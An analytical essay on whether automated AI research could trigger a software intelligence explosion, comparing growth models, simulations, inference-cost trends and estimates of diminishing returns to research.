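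Opinions about this differ widely. Nathan Lambert, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), predicts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering of running models across many chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". A LessWrong post, *beliefs and position mid 2026*, gives a 50% chance that transformers will have found a better design by 2030. Eth and Davidson call it only "conceivable" that automated researchers would abandon machine learning altogether and design AI systems explicitly.

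Convincing evidence would be an AI-discovered design that beats the transformer by a wide margin, keeps its lead as models get larger, and makes an hour's worth of research far cheaper. None of these writers can point to one. The brain gives some reason to think such a design exists, but it is still a guess that costly AI systems will discover it soon.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel had long been sceptical that AI would soon automate most work, because models lack people's ability to learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks this will happen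 soon after AI matches the best AI researchers, because automated research will make so much progress in one year.

A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve problems that had been open for decades, and about a month before Patel's essay, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

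Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better. Ord had objected that they prove things without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that this matters in mathematics, where people want understanding as well as proofs. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can measure that. He also thinks many easy discoveries remain for a persistent system that knows many fields. His example, which he credits to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, is the transformer. Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since some of the main ideas were already in circulation.

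Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a system can score well on a bad measure without becoming more capable. Patel answered that developers already have some good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and could add others, such as how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that better learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models proved useful for much else.

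This is a good argument that AI could soon do a large share of AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A run of solved problems shows that many were within reach, but not how much harder the next ones will be, which is what r measures. Patel predicts that one year of automated research could bring as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. A large enough jump could produce that much progress even if the pace then fell.

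Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, brought forward his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland and his colleagues were responding mainly to METR's measurements of progress inside Anthropic.

Not everyone has changed their view as much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation that Patel published two weeks after his essay, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

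## The view that progress jumps and then slows

People who expect a fast-then-slow takeoff agree with Patel that AI will greatly speed up research, but doubt that the faster pace can last.

### The jump and what follows it

In the growth equation, the size of the jump and the trend after it depend on different things. When AI takes over the research, the software is no better than it was the day before, and only the amount of labour has changed. If AI supplies m times as much research labour as people did, the pace of progress rises by a factor of

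m^λ

The parameter β, which captures ideas getting harder to find, has no effect at this point but starts to matter as the software improves. If r is below 1, each doubling of software slows progress by a factor of 2^(β−λ), starting from the new, higher pace.

The equation also gives the size of the burst. If automation makes progress s times faster, the pace falls back to its old level once software has improved by a factor of

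s^(1/(β−λ))

When λ is slightly below β, this exponent is large, so even a modest jump can lead to a big total gain before the pace returns to normal.

### A burst that fades

This example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7, and compute is fixed. Software has been doubling every 4.5 months when automation suddenly makes research 10 times faster. With these values, that speedup requires about 27 times as much labour as people were supplying.

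The first doubling now takes 0.45 months, or about two weeks. Each later doubling takes 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as long as the one before, which is 23% longer. The pace is back to its old level after about 11 doublings, and the total time is

0.45 × (1.23¹¹ − 1) / (1.23 − 1) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings completed | Software level | Months since the jump | Months needed at the old pace | Pace compared with the old pace |
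|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 times |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 5.4 times |
| 6 | 64 | 4.8 | 27 | 2.9 times |
| 9 | 512 | 10.7 | 40.5 | 1.5 times |
| 11 | 2,048 | 17.2 | 49.5 | About the same |

So software improves roughly 2,000-fold in 17 months, which would have taken about 50 months at the old pace. More than half of the doublings come in the first five months. Progress slows throughout, but for most of the burst it is still much faster than before automation.

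Now suppose that each AI researcher needs ten times as much compute to run. The same total compute then supplies only 2.7 times as much labour as people did, and the initial jump in pace shrinks from 10 times to 2.7^0.7 ≈ 2 times. The first doubling takes 2.25 months. The pace returns to normal after a gain of about tenfold, which takes ten months instead of the usual 15. The burst therefore saves about five months, compared with nearly three years in the previous case.

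The return to the old pace also depends on holding compute fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If the compute for automated researchers grew that fast in the example, software progress would settle at one doubling every

7 × (β − λ) / λ = 7 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 3 months

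That is far slower than just after the jump, but still faster than the old pace of 4.5 months. So if compute keeps growing, a burst can fade without progress ever slowing to its old pace.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran a calculation of this kind many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they thought plausible. They start with an AI system that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. They hold compute fixed from then on.

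| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles if parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup is much smaller than 900 because researchers duplicate one another's work and share compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden treat extra copies as less useful than extra speed. In one of their rough calculations, 30 times as many copies make progress 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times faster, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it another 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times faster, for a total of about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speedup of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious.

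Their starting point assumes that copies are cheap to run, which proponents of the slow-takeoff view dispute. If the developer could afford to run only three copies per researcher, each thinking three times as fast, the same formula would give a speedup of 2.4.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 to train. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would then require a 10,000-fold improvement. They add another four to ten powers of ten for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material and learning methods that biology can't use. Recent progress has been about one power of ten a year, so the distance in powers of ten is also the distance in years at that pace. Yet the largest gain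 in training efficiency they could find was about 100-fold, over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

Since r falls by the same amount with every doubling, its value once software has covered a share x of the distance to its limits, measured in doublings, is

r = r₀ × (1 − x)

where r₀ is its starting value. Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, at x = 1 − 1/r₀. For the middle value of 1.2, that is one-sixth of the way. If the limits are 11 powers of ten away, training efficiency improves about 70-fold before progress begins to slow. A starting r of 2.4 would keep progress accelerating for more than half the distance.

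With the middle values, progress accelerates only slightly before that point. The first doubling of software raises the pace by about 3.5% and later doublings raise it by less, so almost all of the burst comes from the eightfold jump.

The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress happening within four months are 41% and 12%. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took three years. Davidson and Houlden say that 30 years of progress in one year would need about 30 powers of ten of improvement, or a major change in how AI works.

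These probabilities depend heavily on the guess about the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has accounted for half of recent AI progress and growing compute for the rest. Three years of overall progress therefore equals six years of software progress, which requires an average speedup of 6 over the year. Their range for the initial speedup already gives a 60% chance of at least 6, and a 17% chance of at least the 20 needed for ten years of progress. Adding r and the limits to the model barely changes the headline probabilities, but it determines what happens after the first year.

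Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that earlier systems may already have found many of the easy improvements before AI can do all the research. But a burst can still occur in their model when AI's contribution grows over five years, starting with a 10% boost. In that version, the chance of three years' progress in one was 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32%. The rise is probably due to the more favourable r and more distant limits they assumed for the earlier starting date, so it doesn't show that a gradual start makes takeoff faster.

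Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. With the middle values, progress in the simulation would still be accelerating at that point.

### When an acceleration fizzles out

In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress slows because software nears its limits. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, describe several ways it could slow long before that. They ask when AI progress would show a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency improves, while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in too many senses.

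They measure each link in the feedback loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

(response of discoveries to existing algorithms) + (response of discoveries to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

The first term falls as ideas get harder to find. In the simple growth equation with full automation, it equals 1 − β, and the product after it equals λ. The condition then reduces to λ > β, or r > 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold as a "reproduction number", epidemiologists' term for the number of people each infected person infects.

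Cunningham and colleagues' version also covers the period when AI only helps human researchers. Progress could start to accelerate before full automation if the feedback is strong enough. Contrary to what Good expected, it might not accelerate even after full automation if the feedback is weak.

The elasticities can also change, so a self-sustaining acceleration need not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute used by that process by a factor of 1,000, the total falls by just under half. Further work on that process then saves almost no compute until AI can improve the other one too.

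A spurt can also end because one part is close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking whether a change works takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. If so, inference costs could fall quickly in an early spurt while models' capabilities improved more slowly.

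The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at mathematics, optimising algorithms and other work that computers can check, but not much better at messier work. Measured software progress would jump, but general ability would not rise with it.

Two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR that they didn't find the evidence overwhelming for any of these causes, or for bottlenecks on data and compute. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The fast-then-slow view is therefore one of several possibilities. Its proposed mechanisms are plausible, but there is no proof that any of them will take effect soon.

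Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI was to the threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency added about seven points. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency has grown as fast as research effort, which makes r about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must then roughly triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

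Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no productivity gain at the start of this period, their productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the real average would be even further below the threshold.

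But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last ten points, the gain would have been about 15% a point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. Such data would help show how much labour AI is adding.

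### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a different reason to expect bursts. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree and an AI agent to a robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot picks quickly, but once the low branches are bare, running it for longer achieves little. If people spend X on human researchers and Y on agents, the share of improvements still undiscovered is

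h·e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h)·e^(−aX)

Here h is the share of improvements that agents can reach, a is how quickly people find improvements, and b is how quickly agents do. (Cunningham and Shetty use different letters.) The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. If h is 0.4, agents alone can't find the other 60%, however much is spent on them.

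A developer should therefore spend on agents first, then go back to paying people when the agents' returns fall. In the model, the people then make the same proportional progress for each dollar as before, so the agents have brought a one-time gain without changing the long-run pace. Each new generation of AI models that can take the work further brings another one-time gain.

This differs from the growth equation, in which doubling the number of AI researchers always helps by the same proportion. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that the agents of March 2026 could improve a well-studied program as much as a skilled person could in a week to a month. Running the agent a second time would not add the same amount again.

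Several experiments fit this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but that they were not groundbreaking research.

In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, reduced training time by 21% when it was introduced. Two of the contributions made with AI's help reduced training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

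Cunningham and colleagues report a later METR test that compared spending on agents with spending on people for the same kind of task. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, but its returns diminished much more slowly. If AI labour adds almost nothing beyond the first few thousand dollars of spending, cheaper inference won't speed up research by itself, and the feedback loop will depend on models becoming more capable.

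The difficulty of the problems that agents can solve may be rising quickly, though. The mathematician Terence Tao compared AI systems to jumping machines that can reach the tops of the lowest walls. By then, AI had helped to solve about 50 of the open problems left by Paul Erdős, with some 600 remaining, and Tao expected the next big advance in models to solve a few more. Later in 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. This fits the prediction that each generation can solve harder problems, but the advance was much bigger than "a few more" suggests.

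Cunningham and Shetty give the best reply to a slow-takeoff reading of their own model, which is that the improvements an agent finds in AI research can make the next agent more capable. If each doubling of an agent's time horizon leads to improvements that more than double the time horizon of the next generation, the bursts get larger and progress can take off. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty also point out that frequent releases would merge the separate bursts into a smoother and faster trend.

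*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about the model, adds that agents' returns may diminish only while people still do part of the research, because some of the work is still beyond the agents. If so, we can learn little from today's experiments about what full automation will do. This is a fair point, but it also makes the prediction of an explosion hard to test until full automation arrives.

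### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to its own development without causing a takeoff. In his post *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He calls self-improvement "lossy" because repetition and waste increase as developers add compute and agents.

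Some of the loss arises because AI is best at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, while making a model that people find useful means balancing many goals at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at something else. He thinks the best researchers are valuable for their intuition and their ability to manage this complexity.

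Another is that many copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. People also have to supervise them. A researcher might benefit greatly from running three or four agents, but few could think of useful work for 300 every day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share f of the work can be split among n workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

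For example, if f is 0.9, ten workers make the job about 5 times faster, 100 make it about 9 times faster, and no number can make it more than 10 times faster. A smaller source of friction, Lambert adds, is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

Progress could still jump before it slows. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like "a huge step" as AI took over engineering and simple experiments. According to the quotations in *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, by September he accepted that designing and testing experiments would soon be ten times faster, but not that generating hypotheses and building intuition would be. By Amdahl's law, if experiments took up 80% of researchers' time and became ten times faster while the rest stayed the same, research as a whole would be about 3.6 times faster, which would be a large but one-time gain.

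The most persuasive reply came from a reader of Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, which criticised *AI 2027*. The scenario already assumes that automating coding alone would speed up research only about fivefold, and the reader thought threefold was more likely. It reaches a 25-fold speedup only when AI beats the best people at all of AI research, including messy work with data and the search for new approaches. On this view, Lambert is right about AI that helps researchers, but the next generation of systems would have to learn the very work he expects to stay slow.

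A commenter on Interconnects put the same question in terms of Amdahl's law, asking whether the share of research that agents can't speed up is fixed or is "just today's bottleneck". If that share stays at 10%, research never gets more than 10 times faster. If each generation of models halves it, the maximum speedup doubles each time. Lambert's experience of training models is good evidence about where the bottleneck is now, but it can't show how long it will stay there.

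## What an AI researcher costs to run and how fast the cost falls

The size of the initial jump depends on how much research labour AI supplies on the day it takes over research. For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, this depends on how many tokens the chips can produce in a day and how many tokens it takes to do a day of research. Nobody knows either number well, and guesses about the second differ by factors of thousands.

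### How many AI researchers one developer could run

Chan and colleagues do the sum for OpenAI, following a method that Denain, Ho and Sevilla published in 2025. They put OpenAI's inference capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. For the second number they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed to compare models with human experts. In runs of up to eight hours, the models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing gives

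10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. The tokens needed for a day's research could be ten times more or ten times fewer, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

This relies on running costs staying at today's level, but people who expect inference to be expensive doubt that they will. The table shows the same calculation with costs 1,000 and 10,000 times higher.

| Running cost of an expert-level AI researcher | Researchers on all of the inference compute | Range with a tenfold error | Researchers on a tenth of it |
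|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today's models | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million | 2 million |
| 1,000 times higher | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 times higher | 2,000 | 200 to 20,000 | 200 |

In the top row, AI labour would far exceed that of a leading company's thousands of human researchers, even if the estimate were ten times too high. In the middle row, the AI workforce would be somewhat larger than the human one if OpenAI used all its inference chips to run it, and perhaps about the same size if it used a tenth of them. In the bottom row, AI would add little until the cost fell.

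The last column is there because customers and AI researchers use the same chips. OpenAI's products have more than a billion weekly users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. OpenAI loses the customer revenue from any chip it moves to research. It could shift a large share of its capacity if research became valuable enough, but shifting all of it would mean giving up the revenue that helps pay for the chips.

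The figure of 500,000 tokens is the less reliable of the two numbers in this calculation. It measures how much the models wrote in a run, and a model can write that much and still fail the task. Matching an expert's day of work could take far more tokens, as Eth and Davidson warned. The figure also leaves out the compute an agent uses to read material such as code and experiment logs.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on AI

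As a rough check, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the list prices an outside customer would pay. That comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used $23,000 or more a day. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

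A Russian news article about the same study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the running time as well. For each researcher, agents ran for 5.7 working days every day, where a working day is eight hours of continuous running. If that figure is an average over the whole research organisation, the two sets of numbers give a minimum price. A tenth of researchers spent at least $23,000 and another 40% spent at least $2,400, so the average bill was at least

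0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260

Dividing by 5.7 gives at least $570 for an agent's working day, or about $70 an hour. That is cheaper than the $120 an hour that Ord used for a human software engineer, but not by as much as a workforce of 20 million would suggest. These agents also can't yet replace a researcher, since they completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

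Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or about $110 million a day, on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $570 a day each, that would pay for at most 190,000 agents, about a hundredth of Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million. The comparison is crude because it uses one company's budget and another's prices. Running a model presumably costs its developer less than the list price, but Anthropic's budget also has to cover training and customers. The number of current agents a developer could run is quite uncertain, but 20 million looks too high if they are used the way OpenAI's researchers use them. Even 190,000 would be a very large research staff if each agent could do an expert's job.

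OpenAI's researchers seem to think the agents are worth the money. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that long reasoning can be expensive at first, but doubted that the expense would last, because developers have several ways to reproduce an existing ability for less:

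- They train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which is known as distillation.
- They write software that gets more tokens out of the same chip. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once.
- They train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- They buy newer chips, which do more computation per dollar.

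Epoch AI's example was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token was about three times as expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

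Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of having AI do a given task falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

A more systematic study from the same organisation, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found an even faster fall. Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

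*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also estimates that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year. To try to isolate the part that comes from better algorithms, it looks at open models, which many companies can run and sell, so competition keeps profit margins low. It then removes the effect of falling hardware prices, which leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

That lower figure is the most relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. A developer that cuts its profit margin makes AI cheaper for customers, but its chips can't run more copies than before. A fall in the price of new chips doesn't let it run more copies either, unless it buys some.

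Suppose the first automated researchers cost 10,000 times as much to run as today's models, so that OpenAI could run only 2,000. A 100-fold fall in cost would raise that to 200,000. The wait depends heavily on which estimate is right:

| Yearly fall in cost | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms alone) | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years |

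Costs fell at these rates while humans did most of the research. The wait would be shorter if AI were already speeding up the work, or if the developer kept adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales and a measure of how well each chip suits running agents. If one developer's capacity grew that fast while algorithms improved threefold a year, the number of AI researchers it could run would grow about 14-fold a year. That would be a 100-fold increase in a little under two years, even if AI didn't speed up research at all.

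### Why the estimates disagree

Hardware and profit margins explain part of the gap between threefold and 13-fold, but the choice of benchmark explains more. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell seven- to tenfold a year on puzzles based on games, but 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Rates can differ even between two mathematics tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

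An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that costs fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. Epoch AI later said this wasn't ideal evidence, because the analysis didn't account for reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that had trained on the test questions.

Estimates of how fast the cost falls also depend on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a LessWrong post, covers programming problems, which are closer to research work than exam questions are. On one benchmark, Aider Polyglot, three ways of fitting a line to the same data gave halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. Over a year, these rates imply cost reductions ranging from 30-fold to 3,200-fold. The data covered only a short period, so the very high figures deserve little weight.

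All these estimates also measure something slightly different from what a developer would pay for automated research. Roodman and Bye's figure tracks the cheapest model available at each moment, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's account of the full study. Most customers don't switch models that often. A developer could move its automated researchers to a cheaper model at once, but it would mainly choose among its own models, while the estimate includes models from all developers.

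Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two further problems. First, AI companies have been losing money, so investor subsidies could explain part of the fall in prices. Second, real work involves failed attempts, checking, and a person who approves the result, and the cost of these probably falls much more slowly than the cost of an exam answer. The second problem seems more serious for research, where a wrong result can waste an expensive experiment.

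### The newest abilities stay expensive

So far, this section has described falling costs for abilities that AI already has. The first automated researchers would depend on a new ability, and there is much less evidence that the most capable models are getting cheaper to use.

Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%, but the new model's longer answers and reasoning added more to the cost than the cut saved. Mid-range models offered 90% of the capability for a sixth of the cost. That is good value for many customers, but less useful to a developer if the missing 10% includes the ability to do research.

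An hour of agent work also seems to have become more expensive inside OpenAI. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, and agents ran for 3.1 working days per day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October, the median daily spend had quadrupled, but agents' running time had less than doubled. Researchers may have moved to newer models or given agents harder problems. It's hard to be sure the hourly cost rose, since the spending figure is a median and the running time covers the whole organisation.

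A high starting price might not last long. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a given level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines steadily in between, the first 100-fold fall takes about 16 months.

But the developer may not benefit from the full fall in price. Roodman and Bye suggest one reason for the early drop could be that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new ability, but loses that premium once competitors catch up. A developer that runs its own model for research never pays the premium, so its costs would fall more slowly than the market price. Pplware notes that the study didn't test this explanation, and that only three of the five benchmarks showed the early drop.

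Epoch AI gives other reasons why the fall in cost might slow. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to do general work on its own, however well a developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other uses. If so, some of the measured fall comes from small models that match a large one on a test but couldn't do the same research.

The starting price could also be lower than Ord expects. His 10,000-fold figure for reinforcement learning rests mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and that the charts had few data points for estimating a slope. Better methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer training method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an established one, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little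 reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a tiny part of training costs.

More efficient reinforcement learning could prevent a scarcity of automated researchers by shifting the expense from each task to training. Falling prices only shorten the period of scarcity.

AI has already begun to reduce its own running costs. The Tribune reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models to customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. The same chips can then do 25% more work. But people still have to do much of the work that makes AI cheaper, because this is one of the areas where agents are least reliable. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs.

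### How much extra research a lower cost buys

Making AI ten times cheaper doesn't produce ten times as much research, because extra copies duplicate one another's work. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a rough formula for the gain in research labour from a new model:

gain in labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (gain in productivity per token)

The exponents follow from two assumptions. One is that doubling the number of copies multiplies their combined output by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, while doubling the speed of every copy doubles it. The other is that compute is fixed. If a new model is c times cheaper per token, the same chips produce c times as many tokens. If each copy also runs s times as fast, it uses up s times as many tokens, so the number of copies rises by c/s. Their combined output rises by

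(c/s)^0.7 × s = c^0.7 × s^0.3

Any improvement in the quality of each token then multiplies the result.

Take a model that is ten times cheaper per token. Greenblatt assumes that most of the saving comes from making the model smaller. A smaller model has fewer layers to work through for each token, so it also runs faster, by roughly the cube root of the cost reduction. That makes it about 2.15 times as fast, and the developer can run about 4.6 times as many copies. The gain in labour is

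10^0.7 × 2.15^0.3 ≈ 5.0 × 1.26 ≈ 6.3

If each token were also worth 1.5 times as much, the gain would be about 9.5.

The formula depends on how hard it is to make an existing ability cheaper to run, compared with making training more efficient. Greenblatt guesses that a change as difficult as doubling training efficiency would cut running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4, but he considers any exponent from 0.5 to 2 plausible.

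In the formula, the amount of research also depends on why the first automated researchers are expensive. If they need 1,000 times as many tokens as expected and each has to write them one after another, each works a thousandth as fast and the workforce produces a thousandth of the research. If each instead makes 1,000 attempts in parallel and keeps the best, it works as fast as before, but the developer can run only a thousandth as many researchers on the same chips. Research labour then falls by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. The price per task is 1,000 times higher in both cases, but the developer gets about eight times as much research from the same chips in the second.

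## How quickly the easy algorithmic improvements run out

Cheaper AI researchers speed up progress only if there are still improvements for them to find. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and each can be discovered only once. The best-known evidence for this low-hanging-fruit argument is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It compares research effort with results in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, keeping progress steady in each field required substantially more research labour over time.

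Computer chips are the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find. Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, while density doubled about 20 times over the same period. This makes r about 5, far above the level of 1 at which progress starts to accelerate, so ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that the effort figure is measured in dollars, which covers equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower.

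AI research has used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples. One is removing duplicate text from training data collected from the web, so that models don't waste computation on rereading the same page. The other is correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Developers had been making models too large for their training data until a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Once a developer has made both changes, it can't make the same savings again.

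### How researchers estimate r

The usual method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If software becomes *a* times as efficient each year while research effort grows *b*-fold, then

r = ln(a) / ln(b)

Tadepalli combines one estimate of how fast models get cheaper to run with three estimates of training efficiency, and concludes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. This gives

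r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

so doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when a factor of 2 would be just enough to keep progress at a constant rate.

Others have applied the same idea to particular fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess engines in 2024. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for several branches of AI in an analysis for Epoch AI.

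| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
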